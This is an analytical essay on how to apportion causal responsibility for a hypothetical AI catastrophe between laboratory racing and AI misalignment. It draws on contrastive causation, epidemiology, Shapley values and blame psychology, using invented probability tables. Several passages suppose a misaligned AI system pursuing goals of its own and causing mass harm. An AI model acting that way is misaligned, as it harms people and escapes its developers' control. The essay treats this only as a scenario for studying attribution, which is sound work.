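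But without a duty, this condition is too easy to meet. The flowers would also have survived if the Queen of England had watered them, and an AI catastrophe might not have happened if a brilliant mathematician had taken up alignment instead of topology. We blame neither of them, because blame needs a contrast that the person had a duty to bring about. Norms enter the account through this duty. Broadbent (2009), who also favours a contrastive account, argues in *Fact and Law in the Causal Inquiry* that what counts as a factual cause is partly a legal question. In the testing example, the law determines what the laboratory should have done, and the facts about the tests determine what would have happened if it had done so.

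### Whether ordinary sentences contain hidden contrasts

People can say "the short circuit caused the fire" without any prior context and without mentioning an alternative. Schaffer compares this with "Ann prefers chocolate", which also sounds complete although Ann must prefer chocolate to something. Defenders of the two-part view reply that the ordinary counterfactual test works well enough without a named contrast. The moderate smoker would not have had cancer if she had not smoked, so her smoking caused it.

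Montminy and Russo also doubt that the effect of stress reveals any hidden structure in causal claims. The sentence "It is illegal in the United Kingdom to drive on the right at noon" is true, but it seems false if we stress "at noon", because the stress suggests that driving on the right is legal at other times. Nobody concludes that illegality is a relation with an extra place for times of day. The stress only adds a suggestion to a sentence that was already complete, and they think the same is true of the claim about Socrates and the hemlock.

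It is also unclear how a listener should know which contrast the speaker has in mind. Schaffer reads "tension caused McEnroe's awkward serve" as a comparison with a graceful serve, changing the adjective and keeping the noun. Montminy and Russo apply the same treatment to "the poison caused the victim's painful death", which would then compare a painful death with a painless one. If the alternative to the poison was sugar, the sentence would be false on this reading, because the victim would not have died at all. Yet the original sentence seems true. "Misalignment caused a sudden catastrophe" has the same problem, because the contrast might be a gradual catastrophe or no catastrophe.

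### Whether the cause depends on the speaker

Schaffer's theory does not make causes a matter of opinion. The encyclopedia entry compares causation with motion. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to her seat and moving relative to the platform, and nothing in physics requires a third fact about whether she is really moving. Once she chooses what to measure her speed against, the result is not up to her. Likewise, asking about an aligned release selects a row of the table but does not change what the row contains.

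Sentences that leave out the contrast are more of a problem, because for Schaffer their truth depends on the conversation. Montminy and Russo imagine an assassin who puts 5 mg of poison in a man's coffee after considering 10 mg. Either dose would kill him. If only those two doses are under discussion, Schaffer's theory implies that someone could truthfully say the 5 mg did not cause the death. In the AI version, a laboratory's directors discuss only whether to release a fatal system in one country or in fifty. By Schaffer's theory, they could truthfully say that releasing it in one country did not cause the catastrophe, which is absurd.

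A contrastivist can reply that "no poison" comes to mind as soon as anybody asks what killed the man, whatever the assassin had been considering. This seems right about how people talk, but Montminy and Russo argue that Schaffer can't use this reply. He says forest rangers don't call oxygen a cause of a fire because they take it for granted and have no alternative in mind. If the absence of poison comes to mind automatically, the absence of oxygen should too, and his explanation fails.

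On Montminy and Russo's account, the relevant alternatives to an event are the same for every speaker. They always include the event's complete absence, anything between that absence and what actually happened, and whatever would have happened if some norm had been met. The event is a cause if at least one of these alternatives would have led to a significantly different outcome. Pressure and misalignment are therefore both causes in the basic case, whoever is speaking. The simple version of their account leaves out preemption, so it doesn't settle the second-laboratory case.

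Judging by the poison example, they have the better account of what makes something *a* cause. But they apply it only to that question and accept that what people call *the* cause depends on the context. So even if Schaffer is wrong about ordinary causal sentences, the choice between pressure and misalignment still depends on the comparison.

### Whether any contrast is privileged

One candidate for the contrast is what would actually have happened otherwise. Steglich-Petersen (2016) defends its importance in *A Reply to Céspedes’ Defense of Causal Contrastivism*, restating an objection he first made in 2012. Suppose Susan steals a bicycle and the police arrest her. We might say that stealing the bicycle rather than buying it caused her arrest, and then add that if she hadn't stolen it, she would have stolen some skis. Steglich-Petersen thinks these two statements contradict each other, because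 "rather than buying it" implies that she would otherwise have bought it. He therefore thinks Schaffer's theory, which lacks this implication, misdescribes what contrastive claims mean.

In *A Defense of the Contrastive Theory of Causation*, Céspedes (2015) replies that there is no contradiction. Even if Susan is a kleptomaniac, it is still true that stealing the bicycle rather than buying it led to her arrest. What she would otherwise have done may affect whether the remark is appropriate, but not whether it is true. He also calls the objection circular, because the contradiction arises only for someone who already accepts the implication. Steglich-Petersen answers that an intuition about a case can support a principle without assuming it, but he concedes that the objection needs the support of his rival two-part account.

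Céspedes seems right about truth. A diner can truthfully say she fell ill because she had the oysters rather than the soup, even if her second choice was the mussels, which were also bad. The law, as Schaffer describes it, also conflicts with Steglich-Petersen's principle. A court compares a reckless laboratory with a lawful one, and the laboratory can't escape liability by proving that it would otherwise have done something just as reckless. In the second-laboratory case, the rival would have deployed instead, so always using that alternative as the contrast would mean that the laboratory's conduct never made a difference.

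Another possible contrast is complete absence, which Montminy and Russo always count as relevant, but it gives a tie in the basic case. Comparing what someone did with what their duty required works better for questions of blame. Because each person has a different duty, though, this contrast may select the engineers' conduct in one inquiry and the directors' in another.

The contrast also has to be specific. Northcott (2008), in *Causation and contrast classes*, lets the contrast be a class of alternatives and finds that causation is well defined only if all of them would have changed the outcome in the relevant way, or none would. "Rather than a slower release" fails this test because a delay of a week might have changed nothing, while a delay of a year might have given the engineers time to find the fault. Someone who blames the race has to say how much slower the laboratory should have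 been and what it would have done with the time.

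## Measuring each factor's share

People who agree that competitive pressure and misalignment both contributed to a catastrophe may still disagree about whether competition "mostly" caused it. The word suggests that competition accounts for more than half of the catastrophe and misalignment for the rest. Geneticists and epidemiologists have argued about such shares for decades, because people often ask how much of a trait comes from genes or how much of a disease comes from smoking.

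### Causes that add and causes that combine

The geneticist Lewontin (2006) argues in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, that some of these questions have no answer. If two men lay bricks, we can measure each man's contribution to the wall by counting his bricks. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare their contributions by volume.

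The philosopher Elliott Sober drew a similar contrast in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988). When gravity and an electric force both act on a particle, each would produce some acceleration by itself, and the actual acceleration is the sum of the two, so it makes sense to ask how much each force contributed. Genes and environment don't combine like this, since a plant with genes but no soil, water or light wouldn't grow at all.

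In the basic case, a catastrophe requires both competitive pressure and misalignment, so it can't be divided into a share due to each. A misaligned system that nobody deploys, for example, causes none of the harm. *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (2006) says it is widely accepted that a single organism's traits can't be divided this way between genes and environment.

Geneticists often ask instead how much of the variation in a population comes from each factor. But the answer depends on which population they study. Suppose that 80% of systems are misaligned and, independently, half of laboratories are under pressure. By the standard statistical method, the analysis of variance, pressure accounts for two thirds of the variation in whether a catastrophe happens, misalignment for a sixth, and their interaction for a sixth. If 80% of laboratories are under pressure and half of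 systems are misaligned, misalignment accounts for two thirds and pressure for a sixth. If every laboratory is under pressure, misalignment accounts for all the variation, although pressure is still necessary for every catastrophe.

### Why the percentages can exceed 100

The basic case allows only two outcomes, catastrophe or none. These invented probabilities of catastrophe allow for less certain connections:

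| | Misaligned system | Aligned system |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| No pressure | 0.08 | 0.01 |

For a laboratory with both problems, removing the pressure would lower the risk from 0.45 to 0.08, a cut of 82%. Correcting the misalignment would lower it to 0.02, a cut of 96%. Epidemiologists call these percentages attributable fractions. They can add up to more than 100%, as they do here (178%), because a catastrophe can have more than one cause.

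The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman explained such totals with "causal pies". Each pie is a set of conditions that together are enough for the outcome, and each slice is a condition the set needs, much as in the NESS test. *The causal pie model* adapts his example of a light that needs a bulb, wiring, a closed switch, a power grid and a power source. If any one is missing, the light won't turn on, so each is 100% responsible and the total is 500%.

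Now imagine 100 laboratories that each have a misaligned system and are under pressure. The table implies 45 catastrophes among them. If neither factor ever prevents a catastrophe, and either one is never enough in the same case, they divide up as follows:

| What the catastrophe needed | Number |
|---|---|
| Neither pressure nor misalignment | 1 |
| Pressure but not misalignment | 1 |
| Misalignment but not pressure | 7 |
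| Both | 36 |

Removing the pressure would have prevented 37 catastrophes, and correcting the misalignment would have prevented 43. Both totals include the 36 catastrophes that required both factors, because either change alone would have prevented them.

Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, give a similar example with invented rates of head and neck cancer. People who both smoke and drink have 12 cases per 100,000 person-years. They would have 3 if they didn't smoke and 4 if they didn't drink. Smoking therefore accounts for 75% of their cases and drinking for 67%.

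In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that as much as 40% of cancer was attributable to workplace exposures. Some critics replied that smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes accounted for so much cancer that far less than 40% was left. The 40% may have been too high, but the critics' argument didn't establish that, because one case of cancer can require both a workplace exposure and smoking, and so count toward both shares. It would be the same mistake to conclude that alignment research could remove at most 18% of the risk because racing accounts for 82%.

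Percentages add up to 100 if they are assigned to whole pies instead of single factors, as *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* does. In the AI example, 80% goes to the combination of pressure and misalignment, about 16% to misalignment without pressure, and about 2% each to pressure alone and to neither. These percentages describe the invented figures accurately, but they don't divide the 80% between pressure and misalignment.

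Even the number of catastrophes in each pie is partly an assumption. *On causal and preventive interdependence* (Pearce and Greenland, 2023) describes two people exposed to the same two risks. In one version, either exposure alone would make the first person ill, while the second person would become ill only from both. In the other version, the first person is vulnerable to only one exposure and the second person only to the other. In both versions, each exposure alone causes one illness and the two together cause two, so we can't tell from the totals whether anyone needed both exposures to become ill. The AI figures are less ambiguous. If neither factor ever prevents a catastrophe, the number of catastrophes that needed both factors is between 36 and 37.

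Attributable fractions can also leave out cases in which a factor only made the outcome happen sooner. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* cites a distinction between "excess" cases, which would not have happened by a certain date without the factor, and "etiologic" cases, which include those the factor only sped up. If pressure sped up some catastrophes that would have happened anyway, it contributed to more than 82% of all catastrophes.

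### Dividing the risk with the Shapley value

The Shapley value divides a total among factors that work together. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation among the players in a game. To calculate it, we add the factors one at a time, record how much each increases the total, and average each factor's increases over every possible order.

| Order | Increase from pressure | Increase from misalignment |
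|---|---|---|
| Pressure first | 0.01 | 0.43 |
| Misalignment first | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 0.19 | 0.25 |

The two values add up to 0.44, which is the whole increase in risk from 0.01 to 0.45. Pressure's share is about 43% and misalignment's is about 57%. With n factors, the general formula for factor i is:

φᵢ = Σ [s!(n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of the other factors, including the empty set. Here s is the number of factors in S, and v(S) is the increase in risk when only those factors are present.

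Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole total.
- Symmetry: two factors that would add the same amount to every set of other factors get equal shares.
- Null player: a factor that never adds anything gets nothing.
- Additivity: if a total is the sum of two separate totals, each factor's share is the sum of its shares in those two.

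Additivity lets us divide each kind of pie separately. Under efficiency and the null-player axiom, pressure gets all of the 0.01 that needs only pressure, and misalignment gets all of the 0.07 that needs only misalignment. The remaining 0.36 needs both, so symmetry requires an equal split of 0.18 each.

Without symmetry, the other axioms would allow any division of the 0.36. Pressure's share of the total could be anything from 2% to 84%, even if negative shares were ruled out. Mill noticed that people tend to pick the condition that completes the set as the cause. If the misaligned system already existed and the pressure came later, a rule based on that habit would give all of the 0.36 to pressure. The Shapley value does not depend on the order in which things actually happened.

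In the basic case, the shares depend on the symmetry axiom. Neither factor has any effect without the other, so symmetry and efficiency give each a share of one half. But this doesn't answer Lewontin, who denied that there was a fact about how much of the wall each man built. An equal split is a rule for what to do when there is no such fact, and it may be a fair one for dividing a bill.

The equal split, like Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, depends on how we count the factors. Suppose we divide misalignment into two necessary conditions, that training gave the system a dangerous goal and that no test revealed it. There are now three necessary conditions, so pressure gets a third and misalignment gets two thirds. An investigator could then say that misalignment "mostly" caused the catastrophe, although nothing about the catastrophe has changed.

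In a reply to Christiano, Critch said he thought that if humans survive, it will be mostly because of technical progress on bargaining, cooperation and governance rather than alignment. He suggested in passing that the Shapley value could define "mostly because of", but did not calculate it. His claim is about credit for removing dangers, but the Shapley value is the same whether we add the two factors to a safe situation or remove them from a dangerous one.

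With only two factors, the one that is more dangerous by itself always gets the larger share, whatever the risk when both are present. Misalignment gets the larger share in the table because a misaligned system without pressure has a risk of 0.08, while an aligned system under pressure has a risk of 0.02. If the second figure were 0.15, pressure would get 0.255 and misalignment 0.185.

Critch and Christiano disagreed about something close to that figure. Christiano asked why companies with aligned machines would let humans run out of food and oxygen. Critch thought boards would give up their checks on the machines to keep pace with rivals, even if they all wished everyone would slow down. So to use Critch's definition, we first have to settle how dangerous a race between well-aligned systems would be.

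### The probability that a factor was necessary or sufficient

Judea Pearl replaced the single idea of a share with several probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that, when the factor and the outcome both occurred, the outcome would not have occurred without the factor. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that, when neither occurred, the factor would have produced the outcome. The probability of necessity and sufficiency is the chance that the outcome would occur with the factor and not without it.

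Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, show that simple formulas give the first two under certain assumptions. If p is the risk with the factor and q the risk without it:

- probability of necessity = (p − q) / p
- probability of sufficiency = (p − q) / (1 − q)

The third probability is just p − q. The first formula is the attributable fraction again, now read as a probability about one case.

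| Factor | Circumstances | Probability of necessity | Probability of sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | The system is misaligned | 82% | 40% |
| Pressure | The system is aligned | 50% | 1% |
| Misalignment | The laboratory is under pressure | 96% | 44% |
| Misalignment | There is no pressure | 88% | 7% |

Unlike the attributable fractions, the last column gives the chance of catastrophe if a race reached a laboratory that has so far felt no pressure and had no catastrophe. That chance is 40% if the laboratory's system is misaligned and 1% if it is aligned. These figures are useful to a government that wants to know what would happen if more companies joined the race.

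Pearl argues in *Probabilities of causation* that a good explanation needs both necessity and sufficiency. If we looked only at necessity, the oxygen in a room would count as a good explanation of a fire. If we looked only at sufficiency, we could not blame a man who shot someone from 1,000 metres away, because shots from that distance usually miss.

Sufficiency can distinguish the two factors in the basic case, where both have a probability of necessity of 100%. Like Woodward's stability, it is higher for the rarer factor, because the condition that factor needs is more common. Rothman and Greenland similarly argue that a cause of disease has a stronger effect in a population if the conditions it works with are widespread.

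The formulas for necessity and sufficiency assume no confounding, meaning that no other differences between the groups distort the comparison. For example, laboratories under pressure may also build more powerful systems, which could account for part of the difference in risk. The formulas also assume that the factor never prevents a catastrophe. If racing sometimes does, perhaps by alerting a regulator to a second danger, the probability that pressure was necessary could be anywhere from 82% to 100%. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) uses partial knowledge of the causal structure to narrow such ranges.

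Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required a factor to at least double the risk before holding someone responsible. Without confounding, doubling the risk implies that the factor was probably necessary. In the invented table, pressure multiplies the risk from a misaligned system by more than five, and misalignment multiplies the risk under pressure by more than twenty. Both factors easily meet the standard, so we can't use it to choose between them either.

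### Where a small reduction helps most

These calculations are most useful for deciding what to do next. Let r be the chance that a laboratory is under pressure and m the chance that its system is misaligned, and suppose that the two are independent. The table then gives an overall risk of:

0.01 + 0.01r + 0.07m + 0.36rm

If r is 0.9 and m is 0.5, the risk is 21.6%. Lowering the chance of misalignment by ten percentage points would cut the risk by 3.9 points, while lowering the chance of pressure by ten would cut it by 1.9. Alignment work is the better choice if the two reductions cost the same. But if the same money could lower the chance of pressure by thirty points, the risk would fall by 5.7 points, and reducing the pressure would be better.

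The best factor to reduce changes as the work succeeds. If researchers got the chance of misalignment down to 0.1, lowering the chance of pressure by ten percentage points would cut the risk by less than half a point. If haste also makes systems misaligned, though, the formula understates the benefit of reducing pressure, because m would fall along with r.

A funder should not divide a budget 43 to 57 based only on the Shapley shares. They average over situations that may no longer be possible, and they leave out the cost of each reduction. The figures in the table would also be hard to estimate, especially those in the second row, which concern laboratories without rivals.

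Dividing legal responsibility is a separate problem. In *Causal Comparisons*, the law professor Strassfeld considers whether courts could do it by comparing causes, and examines several things it could mean to say that one cause was more important than another. A court would have trouble dividing responsibility for a single AI catastrophe even if it accepted every figure in the table. If the laboratory was under pressure and its system was misaligned, there is at least an 80% chance that the catastrophe would not have happened without both, and the figures provide no basis for attributing more of it to one than to the other.

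## How people choose causes and assign blame

After an AI catastrophe, most of the people arguing about its cause would be voters, journalists and jurors with no theory of causation in mind. To study how such people choose a cause, psychologists give them short stories in which an outcome has more than one.

The best-known story comes from Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser's *Causal judgment and moral judgment* (2008). A receptionist in a philosophy department keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. Professors take them too, despite her repeated reminders. One Monday an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen. Later that day the receptionist needs to write down an important message and has no pens left. People were much more willing to say that the professor caused the problem than that the assistant did.

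Professors and assistants both usually took pens, but only assistants were allowed to. When other experimenters changed the story so that professors were allowed to take pens too, people were less inclined to call the professor the cause. Racing between AI laboratories, like the professor's taking pens, may be common but wrong. If so, people might name it as the cause of a catastrophe even if every laboratory raced, as long as they thought laboratories shouldn't.

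### Motives and blame

In *Culpable Causation*, Alicke (1992) asked 174 students about John, who hits another car while speeding home. Half read that he wanted to hide an anniversary present from his parents, and half that he wanted to hide a vial of cocaine. His speed and the other driver's injuries were the same in both versions. Asked to name the primary cause of the accident, 43 of the 87 students who read about the present named John, compared with 69 of the 87 who read about the cocaine.

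John's reason for speeding had no effect on the crash, so the but-for test gives the same result for both versions. A laboratory that says it raced to keep a careless rival from leading is giving a reason similar to John's anniversary present. If it raced to raise its share price, people might more readily call the same release the cause of the catastrophe.

Each version also included another cause: oil on the road, a branch covering a stop sign, or the other driver running a stop sign. On a scale from 0 to 10, students rated John's causal role above 7 on average with the oil or the branch, but at 3.9 when the other driver had also been careless. A laboratory might therefore seem less of a cause if it points to a reckless rival than if it points to the technical difficulty of alignment. The comparison is loose because the other driver was also the victim.

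In a second study, 290 students read about Robert, who missed a concert after four delays of equal length. The story had four versions, and in each a different delay was the only one that was his fault, such as being stopped by police for driving at 60 mph in a 25 mph zone. The students listed ways he could have arrived on time. In each version, they mentioned the blameworthy delay between 50 and 57 times and no blameless delay more than 36 times.

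The students still took the causal facts into account when they blamed someone. In another of Alicke's studies, 382 students read about a host who puts poison in his business partner's dinner. They rated the host's act and three other possible causes of the partner's death, and Alicke subtracted the average rating of the other three from the rating of the host's act. The difference was 2.75 when the host meant to kill his partner and 1.94 when he mixed up two jars. It was 4.98 when the partner would have lived without the poison, and −0.95 when he would have died or might have died anyway. Whether the poison was necessary affected the ratings much more than whether the host meant to kill.

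### How one person's wrongdoing affects another's causal role

In the 1870 case *Carter v. Towne*, a shopkeeper sold gunpowder to a child. The child's mother and aunt hid it somewhere they knew the child could reach, and the child found it and got hurt. The court held that the seller was not the cause, because the mother and aunt had been negligent.

*Causal superseding* (Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues, 2015) tested whether ordinary people reason like the court. In the first experiment, Sue buys the left half of a pair of bookends, and Bill either buys or steals the right half from a friend. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that Sue caused the couple to own the pair. They agreed less when Bill stole his half, although Sue did the same thing in both versions.

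The later experiments used two people logging on to a computer at once, two people setting off a motion detector, and a game that Alex wins with a coin flip and a roll of two dice. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the average rating of the unchanged factor, first when the other factor was normal and then when it was abnormal.

| Story | People recruited | What became abnormal | Rating when both factors were needed | Rating when either was enough |
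|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookends | 60 | Bill steals his half | 4.40, then 3.37 | Not tested |
| Computer | 120 | Billy breaks a rule by logging on | 4.12, then 2.13 | Not tested |
| Motion detector | 240 | Billy breaks a rule by coming in | 4.11, then 2.46 | 4.62, then 4.53 |
| Coin and dice | 120 | Alex's dice roll is a very unlikely one | 5.19, then 2.88 | 4.27, then 4.46 |

The basic case needs both pressure and misalignment, so it resembles the fourth column. If a prosecutor persuades people that the directors broke a rule by deploying, the system's goals should seem less of a cause, even though nobody has learned anything new about the goals. Similarly, evidence that the engineers hid a failed test should make the directors' decision seem less of a cause.

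The last column resembles the case in which two laboratories deploy at once and either system would have been enough to cause the catastrophe. There, one laboratory's wrongdoing should leave the other's rating roughly unchanged. This counts against the idea that people divide a fixed amount of causation among factors, so that more for one means less for another. Kominsky and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which people held each of several necessary contributors fully responsible.

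### When an abnormal cause gets a lower rating

In all the findings described so far, people rated a factor as more causal when it was abnormal. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, predicted the opposite for cases where either factor alone was enough to produce the outcome. They called this effect "abnormal deflation" and found it in two studies.

Their explanation is that people mix two questions when they judge a cause. One is whether the outcome would have happened without the factor. The other is whether the factor would usually be enough to produce the outcome. If p is how readily people imagine the factor occurring, its score is:

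(1 − p) × necessity + p × sufficiency

If two factors both occurred and either would have been enough on its own, neither was necessary, so each has a necessity of 0 and a sufficiency of 1. Each factor's score is therefore p, which is low for an unusual factor.

Suppose two laboratories deploy equally misaligned systems at the same time. One has always been careful, and the other is known for releasing anything. The careful laboratory's deployment is more surprising, so the formula predicts, oddly, that people will call it less of a cause than the other deployment, even though both laboratories did the same thing.

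Quillien's *When do we think that X caused Y?* describes and reanalyses a later experiment by Morris and colleagues that measured these effects in detail. In the experiment's scenario, Joe draws one ball from each of two boxes without looking. In one version, he wins a dollar only if he gets a green ball from the first box and a blue ball from the second. In the other, either ball is enough. The experimenters varied the proportion of winning balls in each box from 10% to 100%.

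When Joe needed both balls, people gave the green ball more credit if green balls were rare or blue balls were common. When either ball was enough, both effects reversed, though the effect of the blue balls was weak and came mostly from cases in which Joe was certain to draw a blue ball.

### Three explanations of the effect of norms

Alicke thinks the wish to blame someone distorts people's judgment. People decide who behaved badly, then overstate that person's causal role to justify blaming them. The same wish could also lead people to understate the role of anyone they want to excuse.

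According to the psychologists Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann, the question "Who caused the problem?" is ambiguous. It can mean "Whose act brought it about?" or "Who is accountable for it?", and people who read it in the second sense have good reason to mention broken rules. In Samland and Waldmann's experiments, a broken rule affected people's answers less if the person who broke it hadn't known about it, which makes sense if they were answering a question about accountability. On this view, someone who says "racing caused it" after a catastrophe may understand the causes accurately and be talking about guilt.

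To judge a cause, people think of other ways things could have gone. *Causality, Normality, and Sampling Propensity* (Icard and Knobe, 2016) explains the results by proposing that people think of normal alternatives more readily than abnormal ones. The paper treats this as drawing random samples from a set of possible situations, with the normal ones more likely to come up. People blame the professor for the missing pens because they more easily imagine a Monday on which he obeys the rule than one on which the assistant doesn't take a pen.

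The wish to blame can't account for all the results. In one version of the computer story, the two people log on at the same moment and accidentally delete emails containing dangerous viruses. The outcome is good, so nobody needs to be excused for it. Participants still rated the rule-abiding Suzy as less of a cause when Billy had broken a rule (2.90 instead of 4.27). Joe's coloured balls can't deserve blame either. And if people just wanted to blame rule-breakers, breaking a rule should raise a person's rating even when either act was enough, not only when both were needed.

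Experiments with faulty artifacts are hard to reconcile with Samland and Waldmann's account. People rate a device as more of a cause when it malfunctions, much as they do a person who acts immorally, although hardly anyone thinks a device is accountable. Misalignment is a fault in an artifact, so these results suggest that people could see a misaligned AI system as the cause without thinking it had done anything wrong.

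Blame may still distort some causal judgments, and Kominsky and colleagues don't claim to have ruled this out. Blame easily explains Alicke's results with the cocaine, whereas the sampling account needs an extra assumption, perhaps that we find it easier to imagine John staying at home when his errand was disreputable. Research that Elizabeth Gilbert describes for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology gives some support to this kind of assumption. When a character, Julia, had relevant knowledge, participants thought of ways to prevent the outcome that were more under her control, and they then rated her as more of a cause. By the same process, a leaked memo showing that the directors knew about a failed safety test could make their decision seem more of a cause.

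### What the sampling account predicts for the basic case

Quillien proposes a measure of how strongly a factor seems to be the cause. The factor's score is its correlation with the outcome across the many ways the situation could have gone, weighted by how likely each one is. The correlation is 1 if the factor and the outcome always occur together, and 0 if knowing whether one occurred doesn't help predict the other.

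Suppose that pressure has a prior probability of 0.9 and misalignment, independently, 0.3. These are invented figures. In 1,000 imagined situations we would expect:

| | Misaligned system | Aligned system |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure | 270, all catastrophes | 630, no catastrophe |
| No pressure | 30, no catastrophe | 70, no catastrophe |

Of the 300 situations with a misaligned system, 270 end in catastrophe, and without one there is never a catastrophe. Misalignment and catastrophe therefore go together closely. Pressure is present in 900 situations, and most of them end well. If r is the probability of pressure and m the probability of misalignment, the correlations with catastrophe are:

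- for pressure, √[m(1 − r) / (1 − rm)], which is about 0.20
- for misalignment, √[r(1 − m) / (1 − rm)], which is about 0.93

The measure selects misalignment by a wide margin. If we swap the two probabilities, the scores swap too and the measure selects pressure, because the formulas always give the less probable factor the higher score. With the original probabilities, Icard's measure gives the same ranking, with 0.97 for misalignment and 0.37 for pressure.

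Which cause people name therefore depends on what they think usually happens, as in Hart and Honoré's account of abnormal conditions. Moral views can also affect the choice, if people more readily imagine situations without wrongdoing. Suppose someone knows that racing is common but thinks it outrageous, and so imagines it in only 20% of situations. With misalignment still at 30%, pressure scores 0.51 and misalignment 0.39, so that person would name pressure as the cause.

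Quillien and Lucas, in *Counterfactuals and the logic of causal selection*, add that people tend to imagine situations close to what actually happened. In their fuller model, people keep each independent factor as it was with probability s and otherwise redraw it from its prior probability. Their experiments were best fitted by s = 0.73. In the basic case, this value raises pressure's score to 0.32 and leaves misalignment's at 0.93. This adjustment can't reverse the order, because people still imagine the more probable factor more often.

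In the haste case's equations, by contrast, pressure guarantees both deployment and misalignment, and nobody deploys without it. Pressure and catastrophe therefore always occur together, so pressure gets the highest possible score, 1, however common racing is. Someone who believes that haste reliably produces misaligned systems should be much more inclined to blame the race.

Quillien and Lucas reanalysed nine studies, including one that asked to what extent each state Joe Biden won in 2020 caused his victory. Their model fitted the answers well, but so did Icard's, and they had to run four new experiments with more complicated games to find evidence favouring their own. The measure also has trouble with preemption. Quillien admits that it gives Billy some credit for breaking the bottle even when Suzy's rock got there first. Quillien and Lucas answer that people rule out such factors before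 comparing causes. The measure can help explain why people pick pressure or misalignment as the cause, but it only applies once they have worked out which factors contributed.

### Early and late causes

People who trace a catastrophe back to the race are choosing an early cause over a later one. Older studies that Kominsky and colleagues review found that people see the first person in a causal chain as less of a cause if the second acted voluntarily. This suggests that people would see the race as less of a cause if the laboratory seemed to have acted freely.

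A bad motive at the start of a chain of events can shift blame back to the first actor. In a study by Alicke, with 112 students, Jack writes to the president of Henry's company about Henry's alcoholism. The president investigates, Henry loses his job, and eventually his marriage breaks down. When Jack meant well, students gave him 10% of the blame and the president 71%. When his motive was bad, they gave him 49% and the president 38%. Across four stories like this, when the first actor's motive was bad, students rated him as more of a cause of every later event, including those he had no further part in.

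A cause can come early and still seem strong. *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition* (Gerstenberg, 2024) describes an experiment with animated billiard balls in which the first ball hits the second, which knocks the third through a gate. People rated the first ball highly as a cause and the second somewhat lower. Without the second ball, the first would have hit the third directly and still sent it through the gate.

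Gerstenberg concludes that people care whether a cause made a difference to the outcome and whether it affected how the outcome came about. The second ball only affected how the outcome came about. The same is true of the first laboratory's deployment in the second-laboratory case, since the rival would have caused a catastrophe anyway. We might therefore expect people to call that deployment a cause, but to rate it below the pressure that would have led one laboratory or the other to deploy.

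More recent evidence suggests that the sampling models may undervalue early causes. In *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning* (2026), Rehder, Zheng and colleagues taught 47 New York University students about four hormones in mice. Hormone A usually produces B, and either B or another hormone, C, can produce D. The students then rated how much D was present because of each of the other hormones. Across all the judgments, the predictions of the two best models had a correlation of about 0.95 with the students' average ratings. But when a mouse had all four hormones, both models predicted lower ratings than the students gave, especially for A, the most distant cause.

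If people treat racing as they treated hormone A, they may rate it as more of a cause than its correlation score predicts. The evidence for this is thin, since it comes from one small study about mouse hormones in which C could also have produced D without A. The models also fitted individual students' causal ratings much less well than the average ratings, with a correlation of 0.73 for individual students.

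### Sharing blame with a machine

In an early study of automated cars, *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people to assign blame for hypothetical accidents in which a human and an automated system share control of a car that kills a pedestrian. If only one of them made a mistake, people blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. If both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less than they otherwise would have.

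Awad and colleagues worried that the public would be too lenient about faults in automated cars, and that juries would be a poor way to set safety standards for them. If directors rushed and a misaligned AI system caused a catastrophe, people might be similarly lenient about the system's faults, focusing on the directors and paying too little attention to the methods that gave the system its goals.

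The comparison is limited because a driver and a car fail within seconds of each other, whereas a laboratory's haste and its system's misalignment may be months apart. Unlike a car that fails to detect a pedestrian, a misaligned system may also be pursuing a goal of its own. If people think the system makes choices, they may treat its behaviour as a voluntary act and lose interest in the laboratory and the race behind it. They may equally see it as a tool and blame whoever built it.

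None of these experiments tested how people choose between competitive pressure and an AI system's goals as the cause of a disaster, or whether they accept "our rivals were doing it too" as an excuse. Most of the scenarios involve minor harms, such as lost pens, missed concerts and small crashes. People may reason differently about a disaster that kills millions, especially if they are frightened or have lost relatives.

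Researchers could test this directly by keeping the events of the catastrophe the same while varying how common racing is, whether a rule forbids it, how often systems turn out misaligned and what motivates the laboratory. They could also ask about causes and accountability separately. The sampling account predicts that making racing more common would lower the causal rating for pressure and raise the rating for misalignment. If Alicke is right, a greedy motive should raise the directors' rating even when racing is just as common. If Samland and Waldmann are right, much of the rule's effect should disappear once people can rate accountability separately.

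### Whether these judgments settle what the cause is

Suppose such a test showed that nine people in ten name misalignment. Whether their answer would be evidence that misalignment was the cause depends partly on why they gave it. Knobe, in *Person as scientist, person as moralist*, distinguishes two explanations of how morality influences judgments about causes. In the first, people have an entirely non-moral capacity for judging causes, and something interferes with it. We should then correct for the interference, much as a judge might tell a jury to ignore John's reason for speeding. In the second, which Knobe prefers, moral considerations are part of how the capacity works, so there would be no purer everyday judgment to recover.

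Philosophers often defend theories of causation by appealing to what "we" would say about a case, and a good experiment is better evidence of that than one philosopher's impression. Woodward, in *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions*, welcomes exchange between philosophers and experimenters and mentions abnormal deflation, an effect that researchers found because a formal model predicted it. But we can know how people use the word "cause" without knowing whether they are right about a particular catastrophe. If the nine in ten chose misalignment because they wrongly believed that dangerous goals were rare, their agreement wouldn't be evidence that they were right.

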